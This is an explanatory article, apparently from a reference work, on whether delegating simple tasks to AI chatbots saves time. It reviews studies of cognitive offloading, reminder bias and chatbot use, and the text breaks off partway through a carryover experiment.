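# Do AI assistants save time on simple tasks? Delegation, measured savings and the cost to users' own skills

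## What counts as a simple task, and when handing it over saves time

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that reply to requests in ordinary language. People use them for long jobs, such as drafting a report or writing software, and for very small ones. For example, someone might open a chat window, type "27 + 56" and wait a moment for the answer, 83, although most adults could do the sum in their heads in a few seconds.

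That sum is one of 24 tasks that Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used in the Stanford-led experiments reported in *The efficiency-gain illusion*. Others were finding the misspelt word in a sentence, naming another word for "enjoy", and summarising a 200-word story in one sentence. A simple task, in this sense, is one that most adults can finish unaided in under five minutes, and often in seconds. That range is wide enough that a chatbot may well save time on a four-minute summary even if it wastes time on a four-second sum.

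### Three separate questions

Arguments about handing simple tasks to a chatbot tend to mix three questions: whether and how often people do it, whether it saves them time or effort, and whether it weakens the skill they have stopped using. Answering one doesn't necessarily settle the others. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for every sum may lose a few seconds each time and still add well ten years later. A trainee bookkeeper may save an hour a day but never learn to notice a wrong total.

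Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for using something outside one's head, such as a note, a calculator or a chatbot, to reduce mental work. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) counts following a satnav as offloading, and even tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture. Delegation is the narrower case in which the tool produces the answer itself. A shopping list is offloading but not delegation, because the shopper still writes it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), which is mainly about AI agents passing work to one another, also requires a transfer of authority and responsibility, but a person who asks an assistant to do a sum remains responsible for the result.

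Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. It shows up in unassisted performance, which is how well someone does a task without AI. Offloading a task does not necessarily cause deskilling. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reserves the term "answer offloading" for the harmful case, in which learners hand over the work a task is meant to train. A pupil who asks an AI for 27 + 56 during an arithmetic exercise is doing this, unlike a shopper who asks it to add two prices. Some losses may also matter less than others. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, give the usual case for not worrying about slower mental arithmetic, which is that calculators are highly reliable, the skill is self-contained, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. They doubt that the same defence covers chatbots, which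 people also use for writing, reasoning and judgement.

### The break-even rule

People should use outside help when doing the task themselves costs more than getting the help. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, take this rule from earlier research on offloading and split the time spent with a chatbot into writing the prompt, waiting for the reply and reading it. With checking added, delegation saves time only if:

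*unaided time > prompt + wait + reading + checking*

The figures below are invented, and show how differently the rule can fall out for a trivial sum and a longer editing job.

| Step (invented figures) | Adding 27 + 56 | Editing a 1,000-word letter |
|---|---|---|
| Doing it unaided | 4 seconds | 25 minutes |
| Writing the prompt | 6 seconds | 1.5 minutes |
| Waiting | 2 seconds | 0.5 minutes |
| Reading the answer | 1 second | 4 minutes |
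| Checking | 4 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Total with the chatbot | 13 seconds | 11 minutes |

The sum takes more than three times as long with the chatbot, and more than twice as long even if the user skips the check. A faster model would barely help, because it can only remove the two seconds of waiting (the model in Yu and colleagues' experiment took 2.89 seconds to reply). *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) states that, in general, the speedup can never exceed the unaided time divided by the time spent on prompting, waiting and checking. If typing the question takes longer than answering it unaided, a smarter model won't save time. A different interface might, such as one that shows the total as soon as the user has typed the numbers.

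The obvious way to check that 27 and 56 make 83 is to add them again. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) lists recomputation among the demanding forms of deep checking. A user who recomputes a sum spends as long as it would have taken to do it unaided, on top of the time spent delegating it, so fully checked delegation of a sum cannot save time. Some other simple tasks are quicker to check than to do. For example, recognising that "relish" means much the same as "enjoy" usually takes less time than thinking of the word.

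Handing over the letter saves 14 minutes if the edit is sound. Suppose that one edit in four changes the meaning of a sentence, that the check always catches it, and that the repair takes six minutes. Repairs then add 1.5 minutes on average, and the saving falls to 12.5 minutes. Huang and colleagues assume in their model that a worker who finds an error does the whole task again. Repairs would then add 6.25 minutes on average, and the saving would fall to 7.75 minutes.

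The same arithmetic reduces much larger claimed speedups. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested that year's AI models on professional tasks that took experts an average of 404 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5 produced its drafts about 90 times faster, but reviewing a draft took 109 minutes, and graders rated GPT-5's work above the human expert's only 39% of the time. Including review, the speedup was 1.12 times if the expert redid every unsatisfactory task from scratch, or 1.39 times if the expert kept asking for new drafts. Lijo recalculates the 1.12 figure assuming instead that failed drafts take no time to fix, and gets 3.56. GPT-5 is an old model now, and better drafts would raise the true figure, but it cannot exceed about 3.7 as long as review takes 109 minutes.

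Very short tasks aren't worth handing over because of the overhead. Tomašev and colleagues describe a "complexity floor" below which the overhead of arranging and verifying the work can exceed the value of the task. They are writing about software agents that negotiate contracts, a very different case from a person typing into a chat window, but the six seconds of typing are the same kind of overhead.

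### What an unchecked answer costs

Not checking a model's work can save time at first. Lijo imagines two analysts who each ask a model for a one-page brief that would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft against the source documents, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the look of the draft, doesn't check it and finishes in six. The second analyst finishes 28 minutes sooner, but somebody will have to deal with the two wrong figures later.

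Lijo weighs this by dividing the minutes saved by the extra errors let through. In the invented letter, skipping the check saves five minutes of checking and an average of 1.5 minutes of repair, but leaves an error in one letter out of four. That is 6.5 minutes divided by 0.25, or 26 minutes saved per error. Skipping the check saves time overall if a changed meaning takes less than 26 minutes to sort out afterwards, which is probably true for a note to a friend but probably not for a letter to a landlord's solicitor.

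For the sum, by contrast, trusting the chatbot's answer is reasonable. If a chatbot got such sums wrong once in 10,000 tries (again an invented figure), a four-second check would be worth making only when a wrong total would waste more than 40,000 seconds, or about 11 hours. Almost the only reason not to ask the chatbot is the time it takes to type the sum.

Overreliance means using or trusting a tool more than its real benefit or accuracy justifies. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that it is a behavior, distinct from trust as a state of mind. Their definition covers both accepting a wrong output and delegating when delegation is undesirable. So a person can over-rely on a chatbot by asking it for things that are quicker to do alone, even if it never makes a mistake. Underreliance is the opposite failure, such as editing the letter by hand out of dislike for the tool and losing the quarter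 of an hour.

Nobody times both routes before choosing one. People go by a forecast, and calibration is how closely their expectations match what happens. A speedup illusion is expecting AI to save more time than it does, and an offloading illusion is expecting it to save more mental effort than it does. In the notation of Yu and colleagues, with hats for predictions, *H* for working alone and *A* for working with AI, a speedup illusion exists when

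*t̂*<sub>H</sub> − *t̂*<sub>A</sub> > *t*<sub>H</sub> − *t*<sub>A</sub>

Overestimating the chatbot's speed or underestimating one's own can produce that result. People may also use the chatbot out of habit, without predicting whether it will be faster. Carryover is the rise in a person's use of a tool on new tasks after using it on earlier ones, and it can happen whether or not the earlier use helped.

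### Less effort, fewer mistakes

Delegating a task can be the right choice even if it takes longer, because the result may be more accurate. Setting a phone reminder takes time and effort, but people do it because it makes them less likely to forget. Gilbert and colleagues describe an experiment that uses points to quantify this trade-off. Suppose a participant remembers 55% of items unaided and all of them with reminders. If a remembered item earns ten points without a reminder and six with one, relying on memory earns an average of 5.5 points per item, so using reminders is better. If an item remembered with a reminder earns only five points, relying on memory is better.

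The same goes for a sum on a tax form. A person who often slips when carrying digits may happily spend nine extra seconds for a total they can rely on. Participants told Yu and colleagues that their reasons for using the chatbot included "I'm not great at math" and a fear of getting the answer wrong. One had already worked out an answer and used the chatbot to confirm it, which can only add time. Saving effort is another reason, since ten seconds of typing may feel easier than four seconds of concentration at the end of a long day.

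Using AI can also shift effort from one part of a task to another. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites research in which office professionals with more confidence in AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking, and the remaining effort went more into verifying and integrating information than into producing it.

Timing a task doesn't measure how hard it felt, so researchers ask people. They usually use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a short questionnaire that grew out of Sandra Hart's work at the Ames Research Center in the 1980s. NASA lists six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (Pahr and Di Bartolomeo, 2025) describes the full procedure. A person first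 picks, from each of the 15 possible pairs of scales, the one that contributed more to the load, and then rates all six scales from 0 to 100. The score is the average of the ratings, with each scale weighted by how often it was picked.

Many researchers skip the paired comparisons and take a plain average, known as the "raw" score. This can change the result. In Pahr and Di Bartolomeo's small study, the seven people who completed the full version averaged 65 with the weights and 52 without. Yu and colleagues also took a plain average, but they asked only five questions, on a seven-point scale, and left out physical demand. Their scores are therefore useful for comparing groups within their own experiments, but much less so for comparisons with other studies. Filling in the questionnaire can also take far longer than a very short task, such as a four-second sum. Even the abridged version took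 Pahr and Di Bartolomeo's participants a median of 81 seconds.

### Free choice and random assignment

Suppose Ann adds 27 and 56 in three seconds. Ben would need 20, so he asks a chatbot and finishes in ten. A researcher who compares the two finds that the chatbot user was seven seconds slower, although the chatbot saved Ben ten seconds. Such comparisons can mislead when people choose whether to use AI, because those who choose it may differ from those who don't, or may find the task harder. When Yu and colleagues gave participants a free choice, people with a more favourable view of AI used it more, as did those who found the tasks difficult or felt less confident in their answers. However, participants rated difficulty and confidence after finishing, so using the chatbot may have affected those ratings.

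Random assignment deals with self-selection by letting chance decide who uses the chatbot. With enough participants, people who would choose the chatbot and people who wouldn't are spread evenly across both groups, and any remaining difference in average time is due to the tool. The trial is less realistic, however, because the AI group now includes people who would never have asked the chatbot. Such a trial measures what happens when everyone uses the chatbot, and may understate how much it helps those who would have chosen it for good reason. Studies that let people choose are still the right way to find out how often they delegate.

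Even in a well-run trial, the average can hide how much AI's effect varies between tasks. In a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, 16 software developers completed 246 coding tasks, some with AI and some without. AI slowed them down on average. But nobody did the same task both ways, and Lijo's reanalysis found that the data are consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

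## Why people seek help more often than it pays

For a little over a decade, psychologists have tested when people turn to outside help, mostly using reminders and search engines. They have usually found that people do so more often than the break-even rule justifies.

### Weighing costs against benefits

Much of this research starts from a 2016 review of cognitive offloading by Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert. In *Framing cognitive offloading in terms of gains or losses* (2022), Fröscher, Friedrich and colleagues note that reminders can save mental effort as well as prevent forgetting. Reminders also take time to set and interrupt people when they go off. Each drawback is small, but someone who set a reminder for every meal and every trip to work would soon find the reminders more trouble than they were worth.

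People can't know in advance whether they will forget something, so they have to guess when weighing these benefits and drawbacks. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) cites research in which people considered their confidence in both the external aid and themselves. Psychologists call judgements about one's own mind metacognition, and many of the experiments below test whether mistakes in those judgements explain poor choices about help.

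A simpler theory, the "minimal memory" view, holds that people store information outside their heads whenever they can. Fröscher and colleagues object that people don't always do so. In experiments from 2015 that Gilbert and colleagues review, participants set reminders much more often when they had three things to remember than when they had one, and more often when arithmetic questions interrupted them. Participants who had to rely on memory also did worse with three things to remember and when interrupted. So people respond to how much they need help, but they may still seek too much of it.

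### Measuring the excess in points

*Optimal Use of Reminders* (Gilbert, Bird and colleagues, 2020) introduced the points experiment described earlier, which lets researchers calculate each participant's best choice. *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting* (Engeler and Gilbert, 2020) describes a typical version. Six numbered circles appear in a box on a screen, and the participant drags them in order to the bottom edge. Each time a circle leaves the box, the next number takes its place, until 25 have gone. Ten of the 25 first appear in blue, orange or pink, then fade to yellow after two seconds. The colour indicates which side of the box that circle must go to when its turn comes. Participants can remember these instructions, or they can drag each coloured circle close to the correct side straight away so that its position reminds them later, like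 an object left by the front door.

On some trials the computer makes participants rely on memory, and on others it makes them set reminders. These forced trials show how accurate each person is with and without help. On nine further trials participants choose. A coloured circle remembered unaided earns 10 points, and one remembered with a reminder earns between 1 and 9, depending on the trial. From the forced trials, researchers work out how many points a reminder would have to earn for both options to pay equally well:

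*optimal indifference point = 10 × accuracy from memory ÷ accuracy with reminders*

For the participant in the earlier example, with 55% accuracy from memory and 100% with reminders, the optimum is 10 × 0.55 ÷ 1.00, or 5.5 points. The researchers then fit a curve to the person's nine choices to find the value at which they were equally likely to choose reminders or rely on memory. If that value is 4, the person's reminder bias is 5.5 − 4, or 1.5 points. A positive bias means the person uses too many reminders, and a negative bias means too few. Someone with a poor memory can set more reminders than someone with a good memory and still be less biased, because the optimum depends on each person's accuracy.

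A bias of 1.5 points lowers this participant's score only slightly. With ten coloured circles per trial, the ideal strategy would earn an average of 575 points over the nine choices. Someone who instead switched to reminders at 4 points would lose 5 points on the trial where reminders earn 5 and an average of 7.5 on the trial where they earn 4, a total loss of about 2%. Real choices are less consistent, so real losses are probably larger, but a wrong choice close to the indifference point never loses many points.

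Most experiments with this task have found a positive average bias, although its size varies. Fröscher and colleagues found a bias of 2.00 points in 63 people, while *Transdiagnostic compulsivity is associated with reduced reminder setting* reports only 0.52 points among its 600 participants. Individuals also differ, and Gilbert and colleagues report that these differences are stable over time. In one study they review, younger adults set too many reminders but older adults showed no significant bias either way. The older adults set more reminders than the younger ones, but they also needed more because their memories were worse.

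### Doubting one's own memory

People who underestimate their memory will overvalue help. In Engeler and Gilbert's experiment, a control group of 58 people got about 50% of the coloured circles right from memory but guessed that they would get about 36%. They were also slightly too pessimistic about their accuracy with reminders. Putting the group's average guesses into the formula gives an indifference point of 3.9 points, while their real accuracy gives 5.2. A group that acted on those guesses would have a bias of about 1.3 points, close to the actual bias of 1.16.

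That agreement could be a coincidence, but other evidence also points to confidence. In one of Gilbert's earlier experiments, people's predictions of their own accuracy were unrelated to how well they did, yet those who predicted lower accuracy still set more reminders. Boldt and Gilbert (2019), in *Confidence guides spontaneous cognitive offloading*, found the same link between low confidence and reminders even among participants who had to come up with the idea of setting reminders themselves.

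Several studies also report that the most underconfident participants have the largest reminder bias. The correlation was −0.31 in Engeler and Gilbert's control group and −0.2 among the 600 people in the compulsivity study. Ngai and Gilbert (2026), in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, planned the same analysis but then decided it would be uninformative, because both measures depend on accuracy in the forced memory trials. A lucky run on those trials makes a person look both more underconfident and more biased. The same problem affects the earlier correlations. Ngai and Gilbert instead tested whether confidence predicted people's actual switching point after accounting for the optimal one, and it did in five of their six groups.

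The best evidence that confidence affects the choice to seek help comes from an experiment, described by Gilbert and colleagues, that changed participants' confidence. Researchers gave participants either easy or difficult practice trials, and described the same level of performance either warmly ("Well done – excellent work!") or coolly ("Room for improvement"). Participants who had easy practice or warm feedback became more confident and set fewer reminders, even though their memory was no better.

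However, the same experiment showed that underconfidence can't be the whole explanation. Participants who had both easy practice and warm feedback became overconfident. If confidence alone determined how many reminders people set, these participants would have set too few. They set fewer than the other groups did, but still too many.

### Avoiding effort and avoiding risk

Remembering takes effort, and people may give up points to avoid it. Chhavi Sachdeva and Sam Gilbert tested this in 2020 by paying participants according to their scores. They reasoned that if people were only misjudging their memories, payment should make no difference, because they would already be choosing the option they believed would score best. Gilbert and colleagues report in their review that payment reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. They interpret this as a sign that people had been avoiding effort, but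 payment may also have made participants compare the two options more carefully.

The formula measures only points, so a person who gives up half a point per circle to make the task easier is scored as biased, even though saving effort can be a good enough reason to take help. Gilbert and colleagues explain the appeal of saving effort with a theory that effort feels unpleasant because it ties up a limited capacity. Remembering one intention leaves less room for others, while a phone can hold as many alerts as its owner likes.

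Some people may also prefer reminders because the result is more predictable. Fröscher and colleagues compare the choice with the well-known finding that most people prefer a guaranteed $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, even though the gamble is worth $3,200 on average. When the same amounts are losses, most people prefer to gamble. If a similar preference explains the reminder bias, describing reminders as a loss should reduce it.

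In an experiment with 141 people, some gained points for remembering while others lost points. The average bias towards setting reminders was 2.00 points with gains and 0.81 with losses. In a second experiment, 300 people did both versions for money, with identical payoffs. For example, a reminder either earned 7 points or lost 3 of the 10 points that the participant already held. The bias was 1.28 points with gains and 0.58 with losses, although accuracy was the same. So part of the bias depends on how the payoffs are described, but participants in both experiments still set too many reminders when the payoffs were described as losses.

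### Sticking with the last method used

People may also use a tool just because they used it last time. In an experiment by Chiara Scarampi and Sam Gilbert, participants first had to use either reminders or their own memory, and could then choose freely. Gilbert and colleagues report that participants tended to stick with the method they had just used. This habit can favour memory as well as reminders, so it doesn't by itself explain why people lean towards reminders. In Engeler and Gilbert's version of the points task, for instance, every participant had to use memory on five trials and reminders on only four. But the habit could keep people using a tool long after their reason for using it had gone.

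Benjamin Storm, Sean Stone and Aaron Benjamin (2016) found a similar carryover with Google. One group had to answer difficult trivia questions from memory, and another had to look up the answers. Both groups could then use either method to answer easier questions, such as "What is a baby goat called?" (UC Santa Cruz, *Study finds that the more you Google, the more likely you are*). In three experiments, people who had used Google for the difficult questions were more likely to use it for the easier ones. According to Neuroscience News' *Cognitive Offloading*, they also spent less time trying to remember before they searched, and 30% of them did not try to answer any of the easier questions from memory.

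The experiments show that searching earlier makes people more likely to search later. Convenience doesn't seem to explain this, because the effect persisted when participants had to get up from a sofa and search on an old, slow iPod touch. But the experiments don't show that the later searching was excessive. People were more accurate when they searched than when they didn't, so at least some of the searches were worthwhile. The clearest waste would be searching for an answer the person already knew, such as the name for a baby goat.

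Internet access can also make people less willing to say they know something. In *Access to the Internet influences our willingness to answer questions*, Risko describes an experiment in which participants said whether they knew the answers to general-knowledge questions, such as what the capital of France is. They had to give the answer if they said yes, and if they said no, they had to look it up when they had internet access and otherwise moved on to the next question. The University of Waterloo reports that about 100 people took part, and that with internet access they were about 5% more likely to say they didn't know an answer.

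Avoiding effort can't easily explain that result, because saying "I don't know" meant extra work only for participants with internet access, who then had to search. The researchers suggest instead that people enjoy finding out the answer or want to check what they think they know, and that a wrong answer may feel less acceptable when people can look up the right one. These would also be reasons to ask a chatbot about something one half remembers. Still, the difference was only 5%, so most answers were presumably unaffected.

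### Training people to choose better

Advice can remove the bias. Engeler and Gilbert describe an earlier experiment with the points task in which researchers told one group which option would probably score more, and that group no longer set too many reminders. People rarely get such advice outside a laboratory, so researchers have tried to teach them to judge their own memory.

Engeler and Gilbert recruited 116 people online and trained half of them to predict their own scores. Before each of nine forced trials, people in the trained group predicted how many coloured circles they would get right. Afterwards they saw their prediction, their actual score and whether they had underestimated, overestimated or accurately estimated their ability. The trained group underestimated their unaided accuracy by less than one percentage point on average, compared with about 15 points in the control group.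 But they still set too many reminders. Their average bias was 1.64 points, against 1.16 in the control group, so if anything they did slightly worse.

One possible reason is that everyone received the same $7.50 however they scored, so they had little incentive to make the effort to remember. Ngai and Gilbert offered a £1 bonus to everyone who scored in the top half, shortened the task and cut the training to five practice trials from memory. In their first experiment, with 164 people, the training roughly halved the bias. Those who made predictions and received feedback had an average bias of 0.81 points, compared with 1.60 among those who only practised. Because the researchers had changed both the payment and the task, it isn't clear which change made the difference.

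Their second experiment tested which part of the training mattered. They divided 416 people into four groups of 104 and gave each group one more component of the training than the group before it.

| What the practice trials included | Average error in predicted accuracy (percentage points) | Average distance from optimal indifference point | Average reminder bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice only | 25.4 | 2.42 | 0.79 |
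| Practice and predictions | 28.2 | 2.29 | 0.71 |
| Practice, predictions and actual scores | 17.5 | 1.86 | 0.38 |
| All of these, and whether the prediction was too high or too low | 19.4 | 1.99 | 1.13 |

People who made predictions improved only when they also saw their scores. Telling them whether they had guessed too high or too low brought no further improvement.

The result is weaker than that of the first experiment. Ngai and Gilbert had said in advance that they would judge the training by the average reminder bias, shown in the last column, and it had no significant effect on that measure. The group with the full training even had the largest bias. The improvement appears in the distance from the optimal point, regardless of direction. This distance is useful because someone who sets far too many reminders and someone who sets far too few can average out to no bias. But the researchers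 had not planned those analyses, and the overall difference in distance between the four groups fell just short of statistical significance. Even the best group was still nearly 2 points from its optimum. This kind of training probably helps a little when people have a reason to care about their scores.

Other attempts to use feedback have had less success. Ngai and Gilbert cite an experiment in which false feedback changed people's confidence in their memories but not how much they offloaded. In another experiment, people received feedback only once, between two blocks of a task, and their self-estimates improved for only one of four abilities.

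People may also be poor at learning from experience without help, because they remember their forecasts as more accurate than they were and so have little reason to judge differently next time. At the end of the second experiment, Ngai and Gilbert asked participants how confident they had been at the start. On average, participants remembered a figure closer to their real performance than the one they had given.

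### From reminders to chatbots

Reminders resemble chatbots in some ways, but the points task is deliberately difficult. Participants usually got 50% to 70% of the coloured circles right from memory and about 96% or 97% with reminders, so help was often worth having. But most adults get a sum such as 27 + 56 right almost every time. For someone who is 99% accurate alone and 100% accurate with help, the optimal indifference point is 9.9, so even the experiments' highest offer, 9 points for using a reminder, would not be worth taking. The easy trivia questions in Storm's experiments are more like the simplest things people ask chatbots.

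Before each choice, participants in the points task saw on screen exactly how many points they would give up for help. Chatbot users have to estimate how long getting help will take, so the reminder experiments measure only some of the errors chatbot users can make.

Trust in the tool could matter more with a chatbot than with a reminder, because a chatbot's answer may be wrong, while a reminder only repeats the user's own plan. Even so, *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* cites work suggesting that people's confidence in themselves may affect their reliance on AI more than their confidence in the AI does.

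People can also misjudge how well they work with AI. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), participants did better on logical reasoning questions from the US law school admission test when they used AI, but greatly overestimated how well they had done. HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* adds that most of them rarely sent more than one prompt per question and often accepted the answer without checking it. People could overestimate their work with AI while also underestimating what they can do alone, and both errors would make them delegate more.

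Ngai and Gilbert cite a 2024 study of people's real plans, which found that outside the laboratory, too, people were more likely to set reminders when they had little confidence in their memory. It is less certain that the training would work outside the laboratory. Participants learned their scores within seconds of making their predictions, and the researchers tested them immediately after the training, on the same task, so nobody yet knows whether the benefit would last or carry over to a different task.

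Chatbot users would also have trouble getting the feedback that made the training work. A person who asks a chatbot for a sum sees the right answer, but they would have to do some of the sums themselves to learn whether they would have reached it alone and how long it would have taken.

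## How often people give simple tasks to a chatbot

The reminder experiments suggest that people often take help they don't need. Yu and colleagues tested whether people do the same with a chatbot by giving them small tasks with an optional chatbot on the same page. Participants used it on nearly half of the tasks, including some that most adults can do in a few seconds.

### The tasks and the chatbot

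The tasks follow the Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions, a published classification of what people ask AI to do. It has four broad categories: finding information, processing it, following a procedure and writing. Yu and colleagues chose three kinds of task from each category and wrote an easy and a harder version of each, which made 24 tasks. These are some of them:

| Kind of task | Easy version | Harder version |
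|---|---|---|
| Recall | Name one Olympic medallist | Name five |
| Vocabulary | Name another word for "enjoy" | Name five |
| Spelling | Find the error in "The quick borwn fox jumps over the lazy dog" | Find the error in a 134-word text |
| Dates | If today is Monday, what day is it in two days? | If this month is April, what month is it in 15 months? |
| Arithmetic | 27 + 56 | 27 + 56 + 32 + 76 + 189 + 672 + 328 |
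| Short writing | Review a water bottle in one sentence | Review it in five, with pros, cons and alternatives |

The other tasks included mixing colours, explaining how to boil an egg, and thanking someone for coming to a birthday party. In one easy task, participants had to say whether to pull a lever that would save five people from a runaway trolley without hurting anybody, and justify their answer in three sentences.

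In the first experiment, 498 people from a representative sample of US adults did four tasks each. The sample came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each task had an answer box with a chatbot below it running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Participants could ask the chatbot anything they liked, or not use it at all. The researchers counted participants as using AI on a task if they sent the chatbot at least one message.

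For comparison, a separate group read the tasks without doing them and said whether they would prefer to complete each one independently or "with the help of an AI model".

### Stated and actual use

| Tasks | Said they would prefer AI | Used AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy versions | 20% | 38% | 18 points |
| Harder versions | 46% | 57% | 11 points |
| All | 33% | 47% | 14 points |

On the easy tasks, participants used AI almost twice as often as the other group said they would like to. The participants did take difficulty into account, since they used AI much more on the harder versions.

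The gap was statistically significant for 8 of the 12 easy tasks but only 3 of the 12 harder ones. The four easy tasks without a significant gap were correcting the sentence about the fox, explaining how to boil an egg, thanking the party guest and rewriting a clumsy sentence.

Some of the largest gaps between stated preference and actual use were on tasks that almost nobody said they would give to AI. For five of the easy tasks, an average of 2.3% of people said they would prefer AI, but between 21% and 54% of participants used it. For example, more than a fifth used it to work out what day comes two days after Monday.

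The 54% is for naming another word for "enjoy", and it may be too high. In their statistical analysis, Yu and colleagues estimate the gap on that task at 32 percentage points, which would mean that about a third of participants used AI. The rate for any single task is also rough, because only about 83 people did each one. But even a third is a lot for a question that almost everyone said they would rather answer alone.

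### Do people misjudge their own use?

Yu and colleagues interpret the gap as a failure of self-knowledge, in which people use AI more than they realise. The comparison doesn't quite show that, because the separate group stated a preference, and people can knowingly act against their preferences.

Nobody in the comparison answered both questions. The researchers kept the groups separate because people who have just said they would rather work alone may feel obliged to do so. They acknowledge that this prevents them from checking whether any particular person misjudged their own behaviour.

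The two figures also count different things. A person who plans to work out an answer and then check it would probably say they prefer to work independently, but they count as an AI user if they send even one message to check it. Yu and colleagues accept that their measure is rough, and report that some people only double-checked an answer or were curious about the chatbot's reply. In another of their experiments, in which AI users had to send at least one message, one person who evidently already had an answer in mind asked, "Is Simone Biles an Olympic medalist?" It isn't clear how common such messages were when people could choose whether to use the chatbot. To explain the whole gap on the easy tasks, they would have to make up almost half of all AI use there (18 of every 38 uses). That seems unlikely, but they could explain some of the gap.

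Some people may know how much they use AI but prefer not to admit it. The University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?* describes a survey in which about 60% of students said they used AI, while students estimated that about 90% of their peers did. Undergraduates asked to explain the gap mostly mentioned shame and worries about seeming incompetent. The students may also have exaggerated how much their peers use AI. Still, people could be even more embarrassed to admit needing help with a sum like 27 + 56 than with an essay.

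The setting probably also raised the rate of actual use. Someone who wants a synonym usually has to open an app or switch tabs, but here the chatbot was directly under the answer box. One participant in the team's later experiment explained, "I used AI because it was there." Others may have taken its presence as a hint that the researchers wanted them to use it. Participants were also paid to take the survey and had little reason to care about the answers.

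The 47% figure reflects how often people use AI when a chatbot is already open and the answers don't matter much, so it isn't a good estimate of everyday use. Yu and colleagues accept that people with more at stake might use AI at a different rate. They argue that the setting still shows how people misjudge AI in general, which may be true.

### Other experiments with an optional chatbot

No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. Yu and colleagues ran a companion study with 1,237 people and a similar set of 24 tasks, but participants could not choose whether to use AI, so it can't confirm how often people choose to.

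The closest independent comparison involves harder questions. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, also put an optional GPT-4o chatbot into a survey, but they used reasoning puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10.

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people without AI solved fewer than half of the puzzles, and the 238 people with access to the chatbot used it on 53% to 54% of the puzzles. In a second experiment with 485 people, most of them online, the rate was 52%. These figures are close to the 57% for harder tasks in Yu and colleagues' experiment. The first experiment took place in a university laboratory, so high use isn't limited to people who take surveys online. Time pressure didn't increase use, since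 people used the chatbot on 50% of puzzles when they had 30 seconds for each and on 54% when they had no limit. However, typing a question uses up some of the 30 seconds, so a time limit makes the chatbot less attractive.

Use was much lower when *Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026) gave students 16 small jobs to do on a website, such as editing a post, deleting a user or counting the users of one nationality. Fifty of the 73 students had an AI assistant that could do the jobs for them. On average they sent it only 0.25 to 0.39 messages per job, depending on the type of job. Half of the fifty were told to rely on the assistant as much as possible, but they used it only slightly more than those who were free to choose.

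The difference may come from what people had to do without AI. The students could see the buttons and menus they needed, and those without an assistant finished a job in about ten clicks. Participants in the other experiments had to think of an answer. If so, people may be more willing to hand over a small job when it takes thought than when it takes clicking, even if both would take the same time.

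GPT-4o is an old model now, but that matters less here than it would in a test of difficult work. It could already name a synonym or add two numbers, so newer models have little room to improve on the easy tasks. Rates of use may well have changed since then, but more because people have got used to asking AI for things than because models have improved.

### Habitual users and abstainers

People varied widely around the average rate. In Yu and colleagues' first experiment, 17.5% of participants used AI on all four tasks and 20.7% never used it. If every participant had been 47% likely to use it on each task, only about 5% would have used it on all four and about 8% on none. The participants who always used it accounted for more than a third of all AI use.

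The researchers repeated their analysis without these two groups. The remaining 308 people still used AI more often than the comparison group had said they would prefer, on both easy and harder tasks, but the gap was no longer clearly wider on the easy ones. Yu and colleagues suggest that people who use AI for everything, without thinking about whether they need it, had widened the gap on easy tasks.

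Dizon and colleagues found a similar pattern. Differences between students accounted for about half of the variation in how much they used the assistant, while the type of task made no significant difference. Students were as willing to let the assistant delete something as to let it look something up. That is a little surprising, because a mistaken deletion does more harm than a mistaken search.

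In Yu and colleagues' experiment, participants' attitudes to AI predicted their use of it, but their "need for cognition", or how much they enjoyed thinking, did not. Psychologists measure need for cognition by asking people how well statements such as "Thinking is not my idea of fun" describe them. One of the four statements in the attitude questionnaire, "I think I will use AI technology in the future", was close to asking people whether they use AI. But the other three, about whether AI is good for one's life, one's work and humanity, predicted use at least as well. Participants filled in the attitude questionnaire at the end, so a helpful chatbot may have improved some people's opinion of AI.

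Other experiments had similar results for attitudes but not for need for cognition. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people delegated more if they trusted automation in general or believed that the AI would be correct, while need for cognition had no reliable effect. Shaw and Nave also found that people who trusted AI used it more. In their first experiment, people with a higher need for cognition used it less, but in the second this link was weaker and could have been due to chance. Enjoying thinking may matter more when the task is a puzzle, since very simple tasks offer little to enjoy.

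### Using it once, then again

In a later experiment with 592 people, Yu and colleagues tested whether using a chatbot makes people more likely to use it again. The experiment had two phases. In the first, the exposure phase, the researchers randomly assigned people to five groups:

- two tasks with the chatbot, both easy
- two tasks with the chatbot, both harder
- two tasks alone, both easy
- two tasks alone, both harder
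- no tasks, only a personality questionnaire (the control group).

In the second phase, the test phase, everyone did two new easy tasks and could use the chatbot or not.

People who had started with the chatbot chose it for 44.5% of the easy tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who had started alone. The difference appeared on the first free choice and resembles the carryover that Storm and colleagues found with Google.

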